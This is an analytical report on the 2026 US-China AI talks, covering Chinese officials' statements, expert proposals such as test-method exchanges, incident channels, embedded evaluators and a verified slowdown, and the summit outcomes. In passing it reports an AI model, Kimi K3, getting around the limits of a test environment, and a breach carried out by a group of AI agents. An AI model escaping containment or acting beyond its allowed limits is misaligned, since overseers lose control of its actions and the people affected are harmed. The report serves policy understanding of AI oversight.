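Chinese officials answered the September advisory on copied models within a day, but they said much less about the talks. After confirming in May that there would be an AI dialogue, Beijing said nothing more about it publicly for two months, according to Reuters. Officials did talk about AI in general, and their speeches give some idea of what they wanted. People who had dealt with them privately provided some further details.

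### Xi in Shanghai, 17 July

Four days before news of the September talks came out, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". It also said that governments must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". Two years earlier in Geneva, Chinese delegates had dismissed this kind of worry as academic, according to Americans who were there.

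In the same passage Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was almost certainly referring to US export controls, although he mentioned the US only as the place where researchers first proposed the idea of AI. He asked for more caution about the technology and fewer restrictions in the name of security, and Chinese officials repeated the two requests together for the rest of the summer.

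Safety was one of four themes in Xi's speech, along with open-source development, respect for different cultures, and a global system of governance in which the United Nations plays an important role. His most concrete promises were to developing countries: 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. A participant quoted by PBS took the speech as a signal that China could be a reliable partner to the developing world and would not let the US monopolise AI.

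### The foreign ministry, July and August

On 22 July the foreign ministry said it was willing to work with Washington on what the presidents had agreed, and called AI a major challenge for the international community. Reuters reported these remarks, but they do not appear in the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (2026). The ministry may have sent them to reporters in writing or left the exchange out of the transcript. Either way, Beijing made no special effort to publicise them.

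In the transcript, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian discusses AI in connection with a paper on cyberspace that China had just submitted to a UN body. The paper set out a principle of "digital sovereignty", which Lin took to mean that every country may choose its own path in AI and whose products to use, and that none "should be forced to take sides". The ministry returned to the point a month later, in response to American demands that other countries choose between US and Chinese AI systems, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026).

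The principle has a commercial use, since Chinese companies want other countries to keep using their models. It also sounds similar to Bessent's stated wish to avoid a split between the two systems. But the ministry blamed American pressure for the split, so the two governments could both oppose a split and still disagree about how to prevent it.

On 21 August Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told a UN-backed meeting in Xi'an that AI safety had caused widespread worry that year and that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure (Sun 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). He named no model, but Mythos was the best-known example. He warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources, and wanted to break "resource bottlenecks", which presumably include advanced chips.

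### Warnings and complaints before the talks

Beijing's tone sharpened as the talks approached. On 4 September, Chen of Reuters reported that within the past week China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". In the same week, a blog affiliated with state media had criticised Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models.

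Equal treatment could mean two different things. If both countries had to test their models in the same way and report the same kinds of incident, neither would gain much. An equal cap on what models can do would hurt the US more, because its companies would have to wait while Chinese ones caught up. A blog is also weak evidence of government policy, even one with ties to state media. Still, the demand for equal limits resembles a condition for cooperation that some Chinese scholars had set in May, which was that the US should not write the rules alone.

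The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September. His warning about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber drew the most attention abroad, but he listed many other risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) counts six main ones, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen said hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours cheaply. He also complained that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by putting it into foreign AI products.

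He proposed a platform for monitoring AI risks, stronger security reviews and faster progress on AI-specific laws. He also named foreign restrictions on technology as one of the problems. As the head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, he could be expected to describe AI largely in terms of spies and enemies. An official who thinks this way has equally good reasons to want warnings from Washington and to be careful about what China sends back.

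### The remarks on "fear-mongering", 14 September

The next day a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Rao, Curi and Caputo all took this as a rejection of a slowdown.

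Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), gives the full question Guo was answering. The reporter had also asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would put US national security at risk. Guo's words in Chinese mean roughly "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which fits that claim at least as well as it fits the call to slow down. Xinhua's English report left out the second half of the question, so in English Guo seems to be scolding people for worrying about AI.

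Guo did not mention a slowdown. He spoke of promoting AI's "open and inclusive development", but he did not rule out limits that both countries accepted.

State media were less careful. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The complaint about motives was predictable, but Amodei's article did give Chinese readers some reason to see the slowdown as a way of preserving the American lead, because it combined the case for slowing down with proposals to restrict China's AI development.

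### What China reportedly wanted from the talks

Analysts told Reuters in July that China had three priorities: Mythos, how the US would control the release of future frontier models, and whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models. A source familiar with the preparations added that China wanted technical discussions and real engagement rather than political talks.

China's first two priorities follow from its having no access to Mythos and no say in how American companies release their models. Bessent could describe the voluntary review system but could not promise how any particular release would go.

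The third priority was partly about trade. Washington could, for example, bar American companies from using Chinese models, which would take away customers and make other countries more hesitant to use the models. Of China's aims, this one also conflicted most directly with Bessent's wish to keep powerful models from criminals.

These priorities are hard to reconcile with the stated preference for technical talks. Experts can compare ways of testing a model for hacking ability, but whether to restrict Chinese models is a political decision. The source may have meant mainly that China did not want to be lectured. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expected a more modest result from a first meeting, such as agreement on what counts as a frontier model. That definition would be technical but have political consequences, because it could decide which companies' models any later arrangement covers.

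China also wanted a visible success. Three people told Chen that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as "a major deliverable" of the Washington summit. This helps explain why Beijing kept the talks going despite the accusations of copying. It also gave Chinese negotiators a reason to accept a modest agreement that the presidents could announce, even if it left their harder questions unanswered.

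Chinese media gave domestic readers an account more flattering to China. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, wrote that China really cared about access to technology and looser export controls, and that the US would concede neither. He expected the talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen Xia does not speak for the government and may have been describing what he thought China should want, but these aims are close to the grievances in the official speeches.

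### Rules at home

China had more written rules on AI than the US did. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, traces the official treatment of loss of control to September 2024. The internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that year whose drafters thought a future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

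An expanded version in September 2025 described a sudden "leap" in intelligence that could come before the AI sought power, and added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

The frameworks set out principles and recommendations but are not legally binding. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures target failures much like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face breach. Chinese standards also allow developers to hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic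 has.

Most of the binding rules deal with other matters. For example, China forbids making an AI avatar of someone without their consent. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that Chinese policy focuses on "real, present-day harms". He said officials think of AI as something like electricity or the car, a technology that regulation can make manageable (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*).

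The tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 showed that the approval process run by China's internet regulator had not produced models that reliably refuse to help with hacking. A regulator can be strict about what a chatbot says on politics while paying little attention to whether it will write an exploit. The test results weaken the Chinese complaint, passed on by Scott Singer, that the US may not regulate its strongest models enough.

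### Two signals that pointed in opposite directions

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were considering curbs on overseas access to the most powerful Chinese models because they were concerned about Mythos's hacking potential. Reuters did not describe the curbs. They could have meant keeping foreign users off Chinese companies' servers, which would do little to stop criminals from using the models, or the more drastic step of stopping companies from publishing model weights, which would do much more.

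Such curbs would have been hard to reconcile with Xi's appeal for open source that same week. They would also have given Washington part of what it wanted without a negotiation. But Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking, then published its weights before the talks. Any curbs officials had decided on by then did not cover this model.

In early September, China signed the US-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific laws. Chen called this "a rare show of tech alignment with the U.S."

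The signature is hard to read as a statement of Chinese policy. Eleven days earlier, Sun had listed faster AI law-making among China's achievements, and less than two weeks after the signing, the minister of state security called for laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. Chinese officials may have seen the principles as an easy way to please Washington before the summit. They may also have wanted to discourage other countries from passing AI laws that could restrict Chinese models. Whatever the reason, signing made it harder for China to complain to Bessent that the US regulated too little.

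### How seriously Beijing took the risks

On one reading, Beijing takes catastrophic risks seriously and wanted help managing them. The best evidence is the 2025 framework, which the regulator published when no talks with the Trump administration were expected, so it was probably not written to impress American negotiators. The guidelines on agents and the possible curbs on strong models also support this reading, since both would burden Chinese companies.

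Chinese officials had further reasons for concern besides the Hugging Face breach. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program that could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. In August Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials could no longer treat escaping models as an American problem. Tse said that such "warning shots" and rapid progress in AI had moved the subject up Beijing's list of priorities.

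On the other reading, Beijing used the language of safety to loosen American controls and gain standing as an equal of the US. Xi, Sun and Chen Yixin all combined their warnings with complaints about monopoly or technological barriers. The new organisation in Shanghai, the offers to developing countries and the wish for a major deliverable in Washington all serve China's standing more than anyone's safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gave AFP a defensive version of this view, saying that China worries that others may use "security" to hold back its technology.

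The two readings are compatible, though some parts of each are better supported than others. Beijing's fear of AI-driven hacking looks real, because Chinese networks are exposed to American models that Chinese experts cannot examine. Its concern about losing control of AI is harder to judge, because officials had written about it for two years but there was little public sign that they had made a Chinese developer delay or withhold a model over it.

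The speeches make clear that Beijing wanted standing and fewer controls. But none of these statements made the AI talks conditional on chips, which is a change from Geneva. Chen Xia's pessimism about American concessions suggests that Beijing may have concluded that pressing for them would only end the talks.

A request that would burden Chinese companies, such as withholding the weights of a model that fails a hacking test, would be a stricter test of Beijing's intentions. A proposal for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents would burden those companies much less and treat China as an equal, so Beijing had reason to accept it on either reading of its intentions.

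## What experts and AI companies urged the two governments to do

In the months before the New York talks, think tanks, scholars and AI companies published advice for the two governments. Their suggestions ranged from a shared glossary to a joint slowdown of AI development. They disagreed about whether the talks should be a negotiation.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings on 14 July, wanted specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce risks, without trading concessions. They took up a suggestion by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for "parallel" action, in which each government would adopt tests and safeguards for its own reasons and keep the other informed.

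Nobody would have to check compliance, because neither side would have promised anything. But parallel action, like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, produces only the precautions each country would take anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that there is too little trust for anything more, and that limits on releasing models might come later.

Other Americans were more ambitious. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

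### Agreeing on terms

On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy called for talks on terminology and risk frameworks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of unofficial talks between her centre and Brookings since October 2019, along with three research reports on AI terms.

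If the governments agree to warn each other about incidents involving frontier models, their definition of "frontier model" will affect which incidents are covered. A definition based on a minimum amount of computing power used in training might exclude a Chinese company that gets strong results from few chips. If the definition instead depends on passing a hacking test, the governments will have to agree on the test. "Loss of control" is no easier to define, since Chinese writers use the phrase in several senses.

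Shortly before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The paper proposed that the two governments agree on a definition of a "genuine security threat", meaning a danger from frontier AI serious enough to justify slowing its development. The phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which wanted to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition".

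Comparing definitions reveals few secrets, and each side can easily see whether the other uses a term as agreed. But the Center for American Progress concedes that a government that does not want to act can always find fault with a definition, and it suggests starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Beijing might also use the distinction to declare open-weight models a purely commercial matter, which Washington would probably not accept.

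By late September, the two governments had not even agreed on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House announcement about "SI incidents" and a Chinese one about "AI incidents".

### Comparing tests and safety methods

MacCarthy and Schonander suggested starting with three risks:

- models that help people carry out cyberattacks
- models that help people make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
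- errors, such as defective code, that could badly damage critical infrastructure

Officials would compare how they test for these before release, including by red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They would also compare remedies, such as ways to keep a model inside a secure test environment. For example, one government might explain how it measures hacking ability, and the other could then try the method on its own country's models, without either having to hand over a model.

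On 3 September, Xiao (2026) proposed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a joint technical group meet regularly to do this kind of work. She also wanted online forums or meetings in third countries where researchers could disagree openly. Some researchers apparently worry that taking part could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

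Exchanging detailed hacking tests has a drawback, because a developer can use the problems in them to train a model. The governments could share their methods and keep the problems secret, but then neither could be sure that the two tests measured the same thing. Reported results are easier to check for Chinese models than for American ones, because many Chinese models are open-weight and anyone can download them and repeat the test.

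The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both countries to publish their research on aligning and controlling AI. It thought the US might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build American safety methods into the models they release. This argument is persuasive for methods that only make a model safer, but many methods also make it more useful, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product. The think tank also proposed that the Americans open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach and take questions from the Chinese side.

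Chinese scholars wanted the exchange to be mutual. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued on 14 May for exchanging evaluation and red-teaming methods, but said China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". China would probably react badly to an American offer to teach it how to test models, however good the tests were.

Of these ideas, exchanging test methods came closest to official policy. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

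### Rehearsing accidents and limiting military AI

In her May essay Xiao also suggested "joint or parallel" exercises on AI accidents. In a joint exercise, American and Chinese officials would work through an imaginary crisis together. They might begin with a report that an AI agent had broken into a power company, then decide whom to call, what evidence to ask for and how long to wait before responding. In a parallel exercise, each government would run the scenario at home and the two would then compare conclusions.

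A joint exercise could teach officials a lot before a real accident. They might discover, for instance, that the Americans expected an answer within an hour while the Chinese needed a day to get approval. But the exercise would also show each side how the other makes decisions in a crisis and what evidence would convince it that an attack was an accident. A government planning a real attack would find that information useful. Parallel exercises with invented details reduce this risk, though they let each side overstate how well it performed.

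Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao similarly proposed that experts break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identify the risk that AI adds at each one. In the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, he also recommended persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and extending it to other strategic weapons. Sun accepts that neither government will reveal much about its nuclear forces soon, so he would start with unofficial talks about which weapons to include. Outsiders could not easily confirm that a military was keeping a promise of human control.

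### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation. She suggests that the governments identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither accepts, which might include attacks on hospitals. Naming only categories would reveal little to attackers, who could use a list of particular systems to choose targets.

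A negative list would not stop criminals, and the governments would find out about a breach only after an attack. They would then have to work out who was behind it, which is often difficult. Still, a list would give either government an agreed basis for asking the other to shut down a gang on its territory, and the government that asked would learn something from a refusal.

Biological weapons may be an easier subject. Xiao warns that AI could give small groups or individuals abilities that once required a state laboratory. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that even Amodei, who wants to keep China well behind in AI, told CBS News the two countries could probably agree by treaty to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. Checking compliance would be awkward, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen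 may contain instructions that nobody should circulate. The governments could compare how often models refuse requests for such help without exchanging the models' answers.

Open-weight models are the main obstacle to this aim, as they were to Bessent's similar one. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using the talks to press China to restrict them. They argue that Beijing would probably be suspicious and that the US would be contradicting its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which praised open models for their "geostrategic value". They would rather both countries study how to make safeguards that survive a model's public release. This is diplomatically sensible, but it would not address the models already available.

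China itself asked for access to the best American models, which would help defenders. Triolo called the request "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to leave it off the agenda.

### Rules for developers before release

In an opinion piece for Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that an incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong, and that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Xiao had already listed testing before release and responsible release practices among the areas where the two countries could converge.

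A minimal rule might require every developer of a frontier model to test it for certain dangers, tell its own government the results and delay release if they were bad. The two governments would have to tell each other at least that the tests had taken place. To check, each would need auditors whom both trusted or some access to unreleased models in the other country, and neither has offered such access.

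The CCTV post also argued that the US should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict releases. The Center for American Progress thinks the US had mostly met this condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI, the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's models and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is optimistic, since the audits were more than a year away and the federal review framework was still secret. But the think tank also helps the American case by pointing out that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so Washington was treating them more leniently than its own companies' models.

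Common rules could therefore be fairer than the existing arrangements. But a rule weak enough for both governments to accept might not have stopped the release of a model like GLM-5.3, whose maker did test it and delay it.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

The most ambitious proposals concerned the speed of AI development. On 9 July Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors recommended that the US and China agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

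On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI systems would soon automate much of AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace such progress. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed.

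The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development, because no company or country would give up its position alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement. Critics immediately raised the problem of competition with China. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the economist Christian Catalini as asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement.

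A lot of money was also at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

### Amodei's plan and the Chinese lead

On 12 September, a week before the talks, the head of Anthropic went further than the employees had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

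He did not propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts:

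- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. They would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way.
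- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the call, along with Musk and Altman. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had disagreed two days earlier.

In the passages that Shultz quotes, Amodei argued that any slowdown by the democracies alone should be "limited by the lead" over China. If American companies slowed down for longer than their lead allowed, he warned, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that the Americans were avoiding, and possibly gain the means to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also wanted the US to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and distillation.

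The US lead may be too short for this part of the plan. NIST estimated the gap for GLM-5.3 at about four months. If that is the US lead, American companies can safely give up only a few months, far less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a big difference. To get the rest of that time, the US must either widen its lead by holding China back or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei proposed both, but holding China back makes it harder to persuade China to slow down.

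Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that Chinese officials were unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had labelled their country a "grave danger".

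American critics disputed Amodei's premises. Shultz says that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers neglect alignment, and that American companies' record that summer does not show them "carefully preventing" failures. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter. Amodei's fear has some basis, since the weak safeguards in several Chinese models suggest that their makers take more risks with misuse. But a slightly better model would not win a war by itself, and the importance of a small lead depends largely on how quickly it would grow once AI systems were doing the research.

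In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie discussion published on 15 September, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe Beijing as having rejected a slowdown. Singer thinks the rejection reflected the state of relations with the US and could change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. On 6 October, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. They proposed that the US threaten to throttle China's AI development and lift the threat in return for a mutual slowdown. This would give Beijing a reason to agree, but it would put export controls at the centre of talks that had made progress partly by leaving them out.

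In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the incident channel, repeated that the US should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

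### Verifying a slowdown

A government that slows its own companies needs to know whether the other government is doing the same. Leicht points out that the industry had not agreed on what to measure, and that choice determines what inspectors would have to see.

Inspectors could check a limit on computing power by counting chips and monitoring electricity use, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the two uses may look alike from outside. A limit on what models can do would require testing unreleased models. A limit on automated research would require people inside the companies who could read internal records and messages, as Amodei's evaluators would.

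Such evaluators might work well within one country. Banking supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, answer to a government that can punish banks. Nobody has that power over both Anthropic and DeepSeek. An American inspector at DeepSeek would see valuable trade secrets, and Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect the inspector of spying. Americans would have the same suspicion of a Chinese inspector at Anthropic. Kokotajlo's proposal to publish everything except the weights avoids the need for secret inspections, but it would hand each company's training methods to its competitors.

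Supporters of a slowdown reply that countries can build the verification tools they lack. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical measures could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, as such measures did in nuclear arms control. The comparison has limits because, as Sullivan conceded, algorithms are harder to count than missiles. Singer, who supports work on these tools, calls the science "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

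The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures. Experts could then find out which checks work before either government has to promise anything.

The objection is correct for now, because nobody has demonstrated a way to verify a slowdown in both countries, but that is a poor reason not to try to develop one. Time is the harder problem, because if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, the tools may arrive too late. Anthropic itself had said that any useful pause would require effective verification and action by leading companies in several countries, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Under those conditions, there would be no pause if the tools were not developed.

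### Narrow talks or none

Many people in Washington wanted much less than this. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress saw a slight chance that the US would agree to a pause, since Chinese cooperation would remove his reason for refusing. But he may just as well have meant that no Chinese promise to pause could be believed.

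Opponents of any talks share Senator Blumenthal's distrust of China, or believe that the winner of the AI race takes everything. They argue that talks would show China how American experts test models and what those experts fear, and would give Chinese negotiators a chance to demand chips, while the US would get promises it could not check. Chinese officials did use the Geneva meeting to complain about export controls, which gives the argument some support.

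The argument against talks applies best to proposals that require disclosure or restraint. China would learn little about how to build a better model from a warning about a runaway agent, and refusing to talk would not stop Chinese companies from publishing the models they already have. Talks also don't have to weaken export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander note that members of Congress were seeking tougher limits on chip sales and on Chinese use of American technology in other countries' data centres, and argue that these hawks could still support work on safety.

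McGuire wants chip controls tight enough to keep the largest possible lead over China, but he still hoped the talks would lead to limits on both countries' AI, which MacCarthy and Schonander thought unrealistic. He says the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety" and, like MacCarthy and Schonander, would keep them out of the safety talks.

### What the governments had taken up by early December

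| Proposal | Advocates | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exchanges on AI risk | MacCarthy and Schonander | The governments agreed in September to a recurring dialogue |
| Shared terms | Xiao; Center for American Progress | No shared definitions known; the two sides use different names for the technology |
| Comparing test methods | MacCarthy and Schonander; Xiao | Bessent said on 10 November that he expected this |
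| Contacts for AI emergencies | Xiao; Center for American Progress | The governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel |
| Exercises on AI accidents | Xiao | No plans known |
| Human control beyond nuclear weapons | Sun | Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors | Xiao | An American aim since May; no joint measures known |
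| Common rules before release | Xiao; Abiri | No common rules known |
| Mutual slowdown | Kokotajlo; Amodei; Goldstein and Salib | No agreement; Trump and Bessent had spoken against slowing down |
| Preparing to verify a slowdown | IFP | No joint work known |

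## What was agreed in New York and Washington

In New York, the US proposed a way for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, which was one of the most modest ideas in circulation before the talks. The two presidents approved a version of it in Washington five days later, in looser terms than Bessent had first used.

### New York, 19–20 September

He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, accompanied by Greer. Sedensky describes discussions over the whole weekend, but Xinhua mentions only Sunday. Axios's sources had expected several hours of talks covering all subjects, so the delegations probably did not discuss AI for very long.

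Trade took up much of the agenda. *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) reports that the teams discussed how to put into operation the Board of Trade, a process the two presidents had agreed on in May for finding goods on which both countries could cut tariffs. They also discussed extending the truce that had ended the previous year's trade war and was due to expire in November. The US had complaints about China's compliance with the truce. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods and, according to US officials, on deliveries of rare earths.

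Bessent told reporters on the Sunday evening that the US had proposed an AI "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and said the two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other, as with any activity that crosses borders. Mueller adds that the two sides discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue, and that Bessent called the meeting a "very successful engagement" on both trade and AI.

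Bessent was describing a proposal and did not claim in these remarks that China had accepted it. Greer was much more definite about the Board of Trade, which he said had "become reality" that day.

Xinhua's account was vaguer. After describing the trade talks, the agency reported in one sentence that the teams had also held dialogues on AI-related issues. It did not mention a notification mechanism or a formal dialogue. He Lifeng may not have had the authority to accept the American proposal, or Beijing may have wanted to save the news for Xi. The second explanation would fit the reporting from Chen's sources, who had said Chinese officials wanted the AI talks to be a major deliverable of the state visit.

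The fullest Chinese statement came on 24 September. Commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, the regular talks that Bessent and He Lifeng lead, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some reports of the statement left out the mechanism, then in its eighth round, which made the ministry seem to have forgotten the 2024 Geneva meeting. The spokesperson said that the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus" on tariffs, the new trade and investment bodies and the truce, but about AI he said only that a dialogue had taken place.

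So this was not the AI-only meeting that Reuters had expected. The teams may still have held a separate session on AI, since both Chinese accounts mention the AI dialogue separately from the trade consultations. Reuters' description fits the next meeting better, because ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the exchange planned for November "AI-specific".

### Washington, 23–25 September

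Trump and Xi held their main talks at the White House on the morning of Thursday 24 September. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He suggested that they continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together to prevent misuse. He also said that people must keep control of the technology. By the same account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

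The remarks attributed to Trump are worded like Chinese official summaries, which tend to make the other side sound agreeable, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The remarks are consistent with this, since someone can think AI is important for humanity's future without thinking it is dangerous.

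For most of the visit there was little sign of an agreement on AI. The clearest result on Thursday was a two-month extension of the trade truce. On Friday, over tea with Xi, Trump spoke of "great strides". Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, reported that the three days had showcased personal diplomacy rather than big economic breakthroughs. The AI news Trump announced that day was that Xi had agreed to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence", as webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reports.

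At 11:29 that night, Washington time, the White House published a fact sheet on the visit that included the dialogue and the incident channel. Beijing made no immediate comment. About six hours later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, sent out a short alert that covered only AI (*Urgent*, 2026). That evening, Beijing time, it published a complete list of what the presidents had agreed.

### The two official texts

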